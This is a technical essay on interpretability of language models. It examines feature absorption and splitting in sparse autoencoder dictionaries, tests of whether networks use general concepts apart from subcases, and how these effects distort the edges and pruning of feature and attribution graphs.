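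Better training can remove the overlap only when whatever distinguishes the child feature from its parent can occur without the parent. Capitalization distinguishes "starts with a capital L" from "starts with L", and it also occurs in words that start with other letters. But whatever distinguishes scarlet from other reds occurs only in red things. For "Einstein", the features "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" can each vary independently, but they also describe Max Planck. To tell the two men apart, a dictionary needs a latent specific to Einstein, which would again fire only when "scientist" does.

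None of these methods changes the language model. In one test, Shen and colleagues took a finished dictionary and moved absorbed directions back to the parents once. Absorption fell from 42 to 28 percent, but the share of variance explained changed by less than 0.0001, so the new dictionary described the same activations almost equally well. A lower absorption rate is therefore no evidence that the network uses "starts with S" as something separate from the words that start with S.

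## Whether the network uses a general concept apart from its subcases

Whether a network's causal graph needs a parent node for "starts with S" as well as child nodes for particular words depends on what the later layers respond to. If they respond to how much of an S direction is in the activation vector, regardless of which word put it there, a graph without the parent omits a cause. If they instead respond separately to "short", "sun" and every other S word, with each leading to the answer S, the parent only summarizes its children, and a graph of the children is complete.

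The choice between the four views depends partly on whether the network uses a general concept apart from its subcases. Some defenders of the strict view recommend leaving the parent out. This loses nothing if the network detects each word separately, but otherwise it omits a step in the computation. Likewise, the arrow from the parent under Woodward's amended rule may describe such a step or may be only a convention.

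Let $x$ be the activation vector, $u$ the S direction and $w_i$ the direction peculiar to word $i$. Simple versions of the two hypotheses are

$$\text{shared reading: } \text{score} = a\,(u \cdot x)$$

$$\text{separate readings: } \text{score} = \sum_i a_i\, h(w_i \cdot x),$$

where $h$ is 1 when enough of a word's direction is present and 0 otherwise. Both formulas can give the same scores for every real word. If the nodes were concepts, Baumgartner's point that no experiment can vary a parent apart from its basis would end the inquiry here. But a researcher can remove one direction from a vector and leave the other in place.

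### The word "short" and the S direction

Chanin and colleagues did this for one word, "short", using a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510, the general S latent, does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered the score for S far more than ablating any other latent did.

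That result does not show which part of the latent matters. Its decoder direction $d$ consists of a component along $u$, the direction of the S probe, and a remainder:

$$d = (d \cdot u)\,u + d_\perp .$$

Since the cosine between $d$ and $u$ is 0.12, the component along $u$ accounts for only about 1.4 percent of the squared length of $d$. The researchers therefore projected out the probe direction and repeated the ablation, which now subtracted only the remainder:

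$$x' = x - z\,d_\perp .$$

Latent 1085 no longer had a significant effect. The large effect of the first ablation had come from the small component along the S direction.

If the readings were separate, the later layers should fail to recognize "short" without the remainder, which contains nearly everything that distinguishes that word from other S words. The score should then fall almost as far as in the first ablation. It did not, so the experiment supports a shared reading. It also shows that the parent direction can affect the output while the parent latent is inactive.

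Separate readings could still produce this result if each word's direction added its own amount to the S score, without a threshold, because reading all of them would then be the same as reading along their sum. A probe trained on those words might find that sum even if the words had nothing else in common. Chanin and colleagues ran their experiments on tokens held out of the probe's training data, which makes this less likely, but the training data may have included other forms of "short".

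The case also covers only one word, one letter and one layer. The task was to name a first letter, so whatever S words share was useful to the network, but in ordinary prose it might handle each S word individually. The researchers did not try the reverse experiment of putting the S direction into the vector for a word like "dog" to see whether the model answers S.

### When the parent alone is the cheaper code

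*HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, looks at families from the side of the dictionary. In its model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of its own with length $\alpha$. When $k$ children are present and the penalty is $\lambda$ for each latent that fires, using the parent alone is at least as cheap as coding the children separately if

$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

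The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two children and $1.5\alpha^2$ for three. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and a penalty of 0.4. The second term in the cost of the parent alone is the error from the lost details:

| Children present | Threshold | Cost of coding the children | Cost of the parent alone | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | children |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 | parent |

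*HiPACE* uses "absorption" to mean the loss of the children's latents, not the case where a general latent fails to activate, as happens on "short". A training method could therefore reduce one kind of absorption without affecting the other.

Zhang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data in 16 settings, and in 12 of them the autoencoders switched codes about where the formula predicts. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts. But the researcher sets the penalty $\lambda$, and the formula only identifies which description of a family scores better under that penalty. The network could compute with the parent, the children or both at any value of $\lambda$.

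The tests on a real model used Pythia-160m and WordNet, a database that groups nouns into categories and subcategories. For each family, the researchers measured how much better the dictionary's decoder directions matched the parent than the children. The theory predicts that this gap shrinks as the family's estimated threshold rises. With family size held constant, the rank correlation was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11 for the 50 families used to develop the measure, and −0.61 and −0.91 for held-out families. Families with randomly substituted children did not reproduce these correlations.

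The researchers adopted this measure after their preregistered test failed. That test measured how often the children of a family shared the same strongest latent. It needed a correlation of −0.6 or lower to pass, and the result was +0.41, which they attribute mainly to family size. The later result held up on new families, so it is probably not a product of trying several measures. But when family size is held constant, a higher threshold only means that the children differ more from one another. The correlation then shows that a dictionary favors a shared direction less when the children have less in common, which is true whether or not later layers use that direction.

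Zhang and colleagues' intervention tests more directly whether the network uses the general concept. They added directions to the activations at layer 6 and measured how much the correct parent word's score rose relative to other words.

| Direction added | Median change |
|---|---|
| Parent | +0.0523 |
| Child | +0.0523 |
| Parent, with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Random | −0.0003 |

The parent and child directions had the same effect, which was much larger than that of a random direction. A shared reading predicts this if the children differ little from the parent, because each child's direction contains the parent's. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a unit-length child direction contains $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 89 percent, of the parent direction. But separate readings could give the same result, since adding the parent direction also brings the vector closer to every child. Zhang and colleagues conclude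 only that the family's directions affect the output as a group, and they call for a test that makes the parent and child directions perpendicular.

The effects are also small. A change of 0.05 in the margin between two words' scores changes the odds between them by about 5 percent. Removing the parent direction, instead of adding it, changed the margin by only −0.0086, so there is little sign that the model depended on it in these prompts.

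### Perpendicular refinements

An earlier line of work looked for the hierarchy in the geometry of the network's vectors. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, started from the idea that adding a concept's vector should change the probability of that concept and nothing unrelated to it. Moving from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal but not whether the word names an animal. They proved that the vectors of a parent and child must then satisfy

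$$(v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) \cdot v_{\text{animal}} = 0 .$$

A mammal vector is therefore an animal vector plus a perpendicular vector for what distinguishes mammals from other animals, like the general and specific features in the toy models of absorption. Park and colleagues found approximately this pattern among 957 WordNet concepts in the vectors Gemma uses to score possible next words.

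If the vectors are arranged this way so that the network can handle the parent separately, the finding favors a shared reading. Later tests suggest less interesting explanations. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with emotions and with categories made of random words. Joy and sadness came out perpendicular, though one would expect opposites to point in opposing directions. The nonsense categories also came out perpendicular. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.02.

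Park and colleagues compared true parents with random ones, and the pattern disappeared for the random ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this contrast is largely trivial. If $v_{\text{random}}$ is perpendicular to $v_{\text{mammal}}$ and has the same length, the cosine between $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{random}}$ and $v_{\text{random}}$ is about −0.71, because $v_{\text{random}}$ appears in both vectors with opposite signs.

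Averaging can produce the pattern too. Suppose a researcher defines the parent vector as the mean of $n$ child vectors. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - v_{\text{parent}}) \cdot v_{\text{parent}} = 0,$$

whatever the network does with them. The differences between the children and their mean also add up to zero, so siblings tend to point away from each other. With four children and differences of equal length, the average cosine between siblings' differences is −0.33.

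Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured similar values in 44 vision and language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. The difference between child and parent was almost perpendicular to the parent at every layer, and the average cosine between siblings' differences was about −0.30. Shang and colleagues represent each concept by the average of its members, so some of this may come from the averaging, to the extent that a parent's members include its children's.

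The pattern does not even require a network with later layers. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, built vectors from a formula for how often words appear near each other, a rate that in their data falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in WordNet. These vectors passed the same test as Gemma's, with differences nearly perpendicular to true parents but not to shuffled ones. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not reflect any mechanism for handling hierarchies. So the geometry shows that a network could read the parent separately, but it is poor evidence that the network does.

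### Changing one level and keeping the other

Interventions on the parent give better evidence. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) edited a word's activation vector at every layer in four models. Given the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted a direction for being part of France, added one for being part of Germany, and checked whether Germany became the more likely answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits succeeded 67 percent of the time for places and 65 percent for people's occupations, but only 35 percent for research topics.

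When Sakata and colleagues instead used the average of the child vectors as the parent direction, the success rates fell to 42, 10 and 5 percent. This suggests that the direction that affects the answer is not simply the average of the children. However, their own directions had an advantage because they were derived from the model's gradients on the same kind of question. The score also compares only the two parents, and does not show whether the model still treats the edited word as Paris.

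*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested whether a city's country and continent could each be changed without changing the other, although the country normally determines the continent. It used distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation vector to swap between two prompts to change one answer and preserve another. For example, copying the country part of Tokyo's activation into Toronto's should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

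The score averages how often the targeted answer changed as intended and how often the other answer stayed the same. At layer 1, the learned parts scored 94 out of 100 for changing the country alone and 96 for changing the continent alone. Swapping selected neurons scored 71 and 72, respectively. The best of four sparse autoencoders scored 73 on both, and the others scored between 43 and 59.

If the network had computed the continent from the country in later layers, changing the country would usually have changed the continent too. So in this family the general fact seems to have its own route to the output. This evidence is limited because the method searched for exactly this separation, and the study covered only 40 cities, which appeared in both the training and test pairs. But *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that treats a city's country, continent and language as three variables, also reports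 that methods can generally separate them. The low autoencoder scores suggest that a network can separate two levels even when the available latents do not.

Truthfulness is a contrary case. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a general direction that separated true from false statements in every domain they tried, with accuracies from 0.85 to 1.00. They then removed the general directions from the activations and looked for directions that worked in only one domain. Removing the general directions first makes the specific ones perpendicular to them, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

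Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each direction on 1,024 factual questions and measured the gap in log-probability between a correct and an incorrect answer. The specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general one narrowed it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of specific ones, which would make it useful for detecting falsehoods but not a cause of the model's answers. They also suggest that it may have done worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test involved only facts. The domain-specific sycophancy direction narrowed the gap even more than the general one.

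These results suggest that the answer varies by family. The evidence that the network uses a general concept is fairly good for first letters and continents, though it comes from one word and 40 cities, respectively. It is weak for WordNet categories, where the parent and child interventions had equal effects. In both favorable cases, the prompt asks for the parent by name, so a network could assemble "starts with S" only when it has to spell.

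### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

A better experiment would swap the general and specific parts of two words independently. *RAVEL* (2024), the dataset behind the tests on cities, already asks whether a method can change one attribute of an entity and leave the rest alone. The same design would work for "short" and "cold":

1. Estimate the S direction from S words other than "short" and its variants, and the C direction from C words other than "cold". If S words have nothing in common except the answer they lead to, the S direction will then contain nothing of "short".
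2. Take what distinguishes "short" from other S words, and remove any component along the S or C direction. Do the same for "cold" and other C words.
3. Build all four combinations of letter direction and word-specific part, keeping the length of the vector normal.
4. Run the remaining layers and ask the model for the word's first letter and, in a separate prompt, for its opposite.

Two of the combinations correspond to real words and two are forbidden.

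| Letter direction | Word-specific part | Expected opposite | First letter, shared reading | First letter, separate readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | "short" | "long" | S | S |
| C | "cold" | "hot" | C | C |
| C | "short" | "long" | C | S |
| S | "cold" | "hot" | S | C |

The question about opposites tests whether the edit left the word's meaning intact. If the model no longer answers "long" in the third row, the edit may simply have damaged the vector, and the model's answer about the first letter would mean little. Swapping random directions of the same length would be another check.

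Real networks may do some of each, so the result should be a number. Let $s$ be the score for S minus the score for C, with subscripts for the letter direction and the word-specific part. The parent's effect is the average change from switching the letter direction:

$$E_{\text{parent}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{S,\text{short}} - s_{C,\text{short}}) + (s_{S,\text{cold}} - s_{C,\text{cold}})\big].$$

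The child's effect is the average change from switching the word-specific part:

$$E_{\text{child}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{S,\text{short}} - s_{S,\text{cold}}) + (s_{C,\text{short}} - s_{C,\text{cold}})\big].$$

The two effects add up to $s_{S,\text{short}} - s_{C,\text{cold}}$, the difference between the two real words. If that difference is 10 and the parent's effect is 9, the letter direction accounts for 90 percent of the difference. Repeating the experiment for many words and letters would show how typical "short" is.

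The researcher should also use tasks that require the parent but don't ask the model to name it, such as continuing an alliterative sentence. For categories, the task could be to extend a property from one member to another. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) suits this task because it trains models on invented words whose categories are never named. Each training sentence gives an entity one property, as in "bisder gruffles deakly", so only shared properties show which entities belong to the same category. One entity then receives a new property that does not appear with its sibling in the training data. The test is whether the model extends the property to the sibling anyway.

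A researcher could estimate a category direction from the other members and remove it from the sibling's vector. If the model stops extending the new property to the sibling but still gives it the properties learned directly, the model was using the category. If the model still extends the new property, it may be relying on the resemblance between the two entities, and a category node would add nothing to the graph for that task.

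## What overlap does to the edges of a feature graph

Even if researchers knew exactly what a network computes, its feature graph would still depend on how the dictionary divides up each family. Suppose a latent in a later layer, the target, reads the activation vector $x$ along a direction $w$, so that its input is $w \cdot x$. Let $f_0$ again be the parent's direction and $f_1$ the child's own, with the weights

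$$w \cdot f_0 = 3, \qquad w \cdot f_1 = 1.$$

When both features are present, the input vector is $f_0 + f_1$ and the target receives a total of 4. The edge from latent $i$ is its coefficient times its weight, $z_i (w \cdot d_i)$. The dictionary determines how the total is divided among the latents' edges.

| Dictionary | Parent latent's edge | Child latent's edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 3 | 1 | 4 |
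| Child has absorbed 78 percent of the parent's direction | 0.66 | 3.34 | 4 |
| Full absorption | none | 4 | 4 |

The middle row uses the amount of absorption from one of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments. Rescaling the child latent's direction to length 1 would not change these numbers, because the latent's coefficient would rise by the same factor as its weight fell.

The network does the same thing in all three rows, but with full absorption the parent latent does not fire and so is missing from the graph. If the child latent is labeled "short", the graph suggests that the target responds strongly to that particular word, although three quarters of the edge comes from a direction that all S words share. If "sun" has no latent of its own, its graph would show an edge of 3 from the parent latent. A reader comparing the two graphs could easily conclude that the network handles the two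 words by different routes.

Averaging the edges over many inputs makes the gap harder to see but does not remove it. If the child feature is present in a fifth of the parent's cases, the average edges over all of the parent's cases are as follows.

| Latent | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 3 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Child | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.2 |

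The parent's apparent effect falls by a fifth, and the child's becomes four times as large. If absorption removed 35 percent of the parent's cases, about the highest average rate Chanin and colleagues measured, the parent's apparent effect would be 1.95.

### Siblings below the pruning threshold

Feature graphs leave out nodes and edges with small effects, and splitting makes effects smaller. Suppose the dictionary has ten siblings instead of one child latent. Each sibling fires on 2 percent of the parent's cases, and its own direction has weight 1.

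| Average effect | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 3 | 2.4 |
| Each sibling | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| All ten siblings | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A threshold of 0.1 deletes every sibling in both dictionaries. This hardly matters with separate latents, where the siblings contributed only 6 percent of the total, but with absorption their combined contribution was 25 percent of the total and eight times the threshold.

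The parent can disappear in the same way. If it splits into $n$ siblings that fire equally often and never together, each has an average effect of $3/n$. With more than 30 siblings, each average effect falls below 0.1, although the joint effect is still 3. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the median letter had 579 fragments. If that many latents shared an average effect of 3 equally, each would have an effect of about 0.005.

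A graph of a single prompt is less vulnerable, because a sibling that fires alone keeps its full edge of 3. The edge shrinks only if several siblings fire together and share the direction.

### What stays the same for the whole family

The totals in these tables agree for a simple reason. For any family $F$,

$$\sum_{i \in F} z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) = w \cdot \Big( \sum_{i \in F} z_i d_i \Big).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the vector that the family writes. So if two dictionaries' versions of the family write the same vector, they give the same total, however each dictionary splits or absorbs the features.

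This result requires the family to write the same vector in both dictionaries. If both reconstruct $x$ exactly, the total over all latents and the constant vector is the same, but the family's total could still differ because latents outside the family may have taken over part of its direction. For example, the latent for the fragment "st" wrote some of the S direction but also fired on "estanding". A researcher who picked out the family by its labels could miss that latent.

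If the reconstruction is not exact, part of the family's effect moves to the error node. Suppose a dictionary recovers only nine tenths of $f_0$. The family's total effect on the child input is then 3.7, and the error node has an unexplained edge of 0.3.

The equation also assumes that the downstream step is linear. Suppose the target instead has a threshold of 2, so that its value is

$$\max(0,\; w \cdot x - 2).$$

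This value is 2 on the child input. The table shows how much of it each latent seems to account for under four ways of measuring effects.

| Measurement | Parent, separate | Child, separate | Sum, separate | Absorbing child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate each latent alone | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Use the gradient at the original vector | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average the gradient while all latents fall to zero together | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
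| Ablate the family together | – | – | 2 | 2 |

Ablating the latents one at a time gives a total of 3 in one dictionary and 2 in the other. The simple gradient gives the same total in both, but that total is twice the real effect, because the gradient at one point contains no information about the threshold. Averaging the gradient along the path to zero gives the correct total and divides it between the latents.

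Ablating the family together is the most robust measurement. If the family makes the same total contribution in both dictionaries, ablating it leaves the same remaining vector in both, so the later layers produce the same output whether or not they are linear.

A total can still mislead when the family's effects have opposite signs. If one child raises a score by 2 and another lowers it by 2, their average effects may cancel even though each changes the score on its own inputs. A researcher should check the signs before adding up the edges.

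### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues average effects over a set of prompts, so their sparse feature circuits can lose siblings to the threshold. To find a latent's effect, they usually compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They ask how a number $m$ would change if the model read the first prompt but the latent had its value $a_2$ from the second instead of $a_1$. Here $m$ could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The simplest estimate is

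$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_2 - a_1).$$

This estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They estimated edge effects with a similar approximation and set separate thresholds for nodes and edges.

Comparing prompts in this way can make absorption look like an effect of the parent. Suppose the first prompt contains the parent and the child, and the second contains only the parent. The effects below use the weights from the worked example, with no threshold in the target.

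| Dictionary | Parent's coefficient | Child's coefficient | Parent's effect | Child's effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Full absorption | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | +3 | −4 | −1 |

The parent feature is equally present in both prompts, and the dictionary with separate latents correctly gives it no effect. The absorbing dictionary shows two large effects with opposite signs. A threshold of 2 would keep both, but it would delete the child's true effect of −1 from the graph with separate latents.

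Marks and colleagues wrote their paper before Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption later in 2024. The limitations they list are the compute needed to train autoencoders, the parts of the model that autoencoders miss, and the difficulty of evaluating a circuit without a practical application. But they did report some results for groups of latents. In their summary of the subject-verb agreement circuit, they shade each group, such as "verb form discriminators", by the sum of its members' effects. If splitting or absorption has occurred within a group, that sum is more reliable than the individual effects.

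Some of the other circuits in Marks and colleagues' paper contain general and narrow latents side by side. One circuit predicts the next item in a sequence, such as a 4 after "A3 … A". It uses latents for succession in general and several narrow ones that recognize patterns like this. The narrow latents may have a separate effect, as the paper suggests, or they may write part of the general succession direction, and their edges alone would look the same in either case.

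As a practical application, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found a circuit of 67 latents, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those. On biographies balanced for gender, accuracy rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, and the classifier's agreement with the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance. The experiment shows that the 55 latents together accounted for most of the classifier's dependence on gender, but not how much each one contributed.

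### Attribution graphs and supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns and normalization factors fixed for each prompt, so the edges in their attribution graphs add up as in the worked example. The weight between two features then depends only on how well the first feature's output, after passing through the intervening layers, matches the second feature's input direction. A threshold applied afterward determines whether the second feature fires.

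Because the attention patterns are fixed, a family's total leaves out any influence the family has on where the model attends. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and "National" has hardly any effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through its effect on attention, which their edges do not cover.

Instead of applying a fixed threshold, their pruning rule estimates each node's influence on the output along all paths and keeps the nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total. Splitting can still cause the rule to remove a whole family of features. Suppose six features act directly on the output. The parent has an edge weight of 3 and the other five have 2.4 each, for a total of 15.

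- If the parent is one latent, it has the largest share, 20 percent, and the rule keeps it first. Four of the other five bring the total to 84 percent.
- If ten siblings share the parent's edge on this prompt, each has 2 percent. The five other features already make up 80 percent, so the rule deletes all ten siblings.

The most influential feature in the first graph is therefore absent from the second.

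Ameisen and colleagues also calculate weights that apply across prompts. The raw weight between two features depends only on their directions, so the parent's would be 3 in the worked example with or without absorption. But raw weights also connect many features that never fire together, and these connections have no effect in practice. One of their remedies is to weight each prompt by how strongly the target fires, which makes the weights sensitive to absorption again. If the target's activation equals its input and the target fires only on the parent's cases, going from separate latents to absorption lowers the parent's weight from 3 to 2.25 and raises the child's from 0.25 to 1.

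Ameisen and colleagues discuss absorption and splitting directly, unlike Marks and colleagues. They describe absorption as leaving holes in general features, such as a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. To illustrate splitting, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that fired on all twelve. Each relevant feature fired on only some of them, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Averaging a single feature's effect over the twelve prompts would therefore understate the effect of the concept "say 'during'", even if the model relied on that concept every time.

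Ameisen and colleagues usually handle overlap by grouping related features into a supernode. In the acronym example, three features fire on "Digital", each for different cases and contexts of the word. They treat the three as one unit because the acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. In other graphs they group features that fire in similar contexts or promote similar outputs, depending on the claim they want to make. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign, which reduces the risk of cancellation.

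A supernode is much like the many-valued family variable that some philosophers prefer, but researchers choose its members anew for each prompt. This suits an explanation of one completion but makes prompts harder to compare, because different members of the family may fire each time. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

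They test a supernode by changing all its features at once. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of every feature in a group and measured the effect on later groups. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the "say DA_" group, as the graph predicted. They call these tests coarse because they check only the direction of the effects and usually report the range of layers where the effect is largest.

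The evidence for individual edges is weaker. When the researchers ablated single features, the measured effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's estimates. The estimates can suggest which features to test, but an individual estimate can be well off. Perturbing the simplified model and the original had fairly similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

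### Grouping latents automatically

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take an hour or two. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. The model first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. This costs about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

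The main test used 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", Gemma-2-2B has to get from Dallas to Texas and from there to the capital. The procedure found a group for the middle step in 97 of the 100 prompts. In two of the other three, a suitable feature was in the graph but the language model failed to group it. In the third, pruning had left no such feature.

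Patel and colleagues kept only the nodes that accounted for 40 percent of the influence, usually 40 to 80 nodes, and the middle step still had at least one feature in 99 graphs. Pruning therefore seldom removes a whole family that matters for an answer, at least on this task. But one surviving member counted as a success, so the result does not show how much of the family's total survived.

Setting every feature in the middle group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them all raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered the prompt correctly. This supports the claim that the model uses the state or country as an intermediate step, but it doesn't show what individual features do.

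Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 other graphs that people had annotated. In a separate call, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick out the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 93 percent of the time for the automatic groups and 67 percent for the human ones. This test favors the automatic method, which forms its groups from the same kind of description. On a fairer test, identifying which texts activated the group's features, the scores were nearly equal, at 83 and 82 percent.

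The same graphs suggest how many latents share a concept. When the procedure used only the 50 most influential features, it put 27 of them into seven groups on average. When it used every feature in a lightly pruned graph, it grouped 208 features but found only about eight groups. So most of the weaker features joined concepts that were already in the graph. The model's instructions to create new groups only rarely encouraged this, but the counts are still consistent with pruning more often removing some of a family's features than the whole family.

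Descriptions don't always show which features belong together. The procedure does not use a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges. It could group two features that have similar descriptions but opposite effects, although its instructions are to keep features that suppress a concept separate. It could also miss a latent like the one for "st", because the description would not show that the latent has absorbed part of the S direction. On arithmetic problems, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found.

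Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, instead use spectral clustering, which groups nodes that have strong edges between them. This is not well suited to siblings, which have no edges between them if they are in the same layer. It could put them all in one cluster with the target they share, which would hide the edges that matter. Uddin and colleagues also admit that their validation is partly circular, because it uses the same kind of ablation that selected the circuit.

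### Why siblings can seem unrelated

One might hope to find families by comparing the effects of latents, but siblings can fail that test. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, a mostly theoretical paper from November 2026, defines causal similarity by ablating two latents separately on each input. If $e_j$ and $e_k$ are the resulting changes in the output, their similarity is

$$s(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}},$$

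where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. When the step from the latents to the output is linear, this equals the product of two simpler quantities:

$$s(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}} \times \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k).$$

The first measures how much the latents fire together, and the second compares the directions of their effects. The matrix $J$ turns a change in the activation vector into a change in the output.

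Suppose two siblings from the worked example both write $f_0$ but never fire on the same input. Ablating either one lowers the target's input by 3 whenever that sibling fires, so the cosine is 1. But the first factor is 0, so their causal similarity is 0. It is also 0 if the later layers are nonlinear, because ablating a latent that isn't firing has no effect, so at least one of the two changes is zero on every input.

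A method that grouped latents by this measure would therefore separate siblings that do exactly the same thing on different inputs. The measure is reasonable for testing whether two latents have similar effects on the same inputs. To find siblings, a researcher should instead compare the effect each latent has when it fires, which here would be 3 for both.

Comparing each sibling with the parent in a smaller dictionary also helps. The paper models a split as several latents that share the parent's direction and divide its inputs among themselves. If sibling $i$ accounts for a share $m_i/m$ of the parent's average squared coefficient, its similarity to the parent is $\sqrt{m_i/m}$. Ten equal siblings would each score 0.32 against the parent and 0 against one another. Their sum would score 1 against the parent, because their combined coefficients and effects match the parent's exactly.

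The paper's own method compares entire dictionaries. It gives each latent a mass proportional to its average squared coefficient, then moves all the mass from one dictionary to the other in the way that minimizes a total penalty, which is small for moves between latents that fire on similar inputs. In the model of a split, the parent's mass divides among its siblings according to their shares, so each of ten equal siblings receives a tenth.

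For absorption, the paper matches a dictionary with separate latents to an absorbing one. In the worked example, 80 percent of the parent's mass goes to the remaining parent latent and 20 percent goes to the absorbing child. All of the separate child's mass also goes to the absorbing child, which therefore gets half its mass from the parent and half from the separate child. The 20 percent equals the share of the parent's cases that were absorbed. This interpretation holds when the family is considered on its own, but in a full dictionary other latents compete for the same mass.

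The match can change completely if latents are compared by their effects on the output instead of their firing. In one example from the paper, the general feature raises an output by 2 on the inputs where both features occur, and the specific feature lowers it by 1. The absorbing latent writes both directions, so it raises the output by 1, the opposite of the effect of the separate latent for the specific feature. The optimal plan no longer matches these two latents, and instead pairs the specific latent with the remaining part of the general one. In a feature graph, the absorbing latent would be labelled as the specific feature and have a positive edge, although the specific feature has a negative effect.

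Grouping features by the similarity of their decoder directions is unreliable. Two nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if later layers respond only to the small part in which they differ, and perpendicular directions can have the same effect. This helps explain why Ameisen and colleagues found that clustering by decoder directions did not produce all the supernodes they needed.

The paper's experiments compared dictionaries trained from different random starting points, using the latents' firing patterns rather than their effects. In a very small language model, one latent fired mainly on "mom", "dad" and "my", and 98.75 percent of its mass went to a latent with the same top tokens in another dictionary. That made up only 54.76 percent of the second latent's mass, so the second latent also partly matched other latents in the first dictionary, which a reader could not tell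 from the two latents' nearly identical labels.

Less active latents differed more between dictionaries. In three larger models, the least active latents, which together had 10 percent of the total mass, accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the measured difference. The most active latents, which had half the mass, accounted for 16 to 29 percent. Mass measures activity, not influence on an output, but narrow siblings tend to have little mass because they fire rarely. Their exact number and boundaries may therefore depend partly on the training run.

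### Claims about latents and claims about families

A feature graph can support precise claims that concern only one latent, even if that latent's label is wrong. An edge of 4 means that, on this prompt and with this dictionary, the latent's vector contributed 4 to the target's input. Ablating the latent shows what happens without that vector, although with TopK encoders it can also change which later latents fire.

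Claims about concepts usually need the whole family, as the worked example shows.

| Claim | Why one latent is not enough | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The general feature had no effect on this prompt | an absorbed parent is silent while a child writes its direction | removing the parent's direction from the whole vector |
| The general feature matters more for "sun" than for "short" | its edge is 3 for one word and missing for the other | comparing its contribution through all latents |
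| The family has little effect on average | every sibling may fall below the threshold | adding up the effects before pruning, or a joint ablation |
| The specific feature promotes this output | the latent may also write the general direction | separating the two directions |
| Two dictionaries show the same mechanism | they may divide the same vector differently | comparing family totals or joint ablations |

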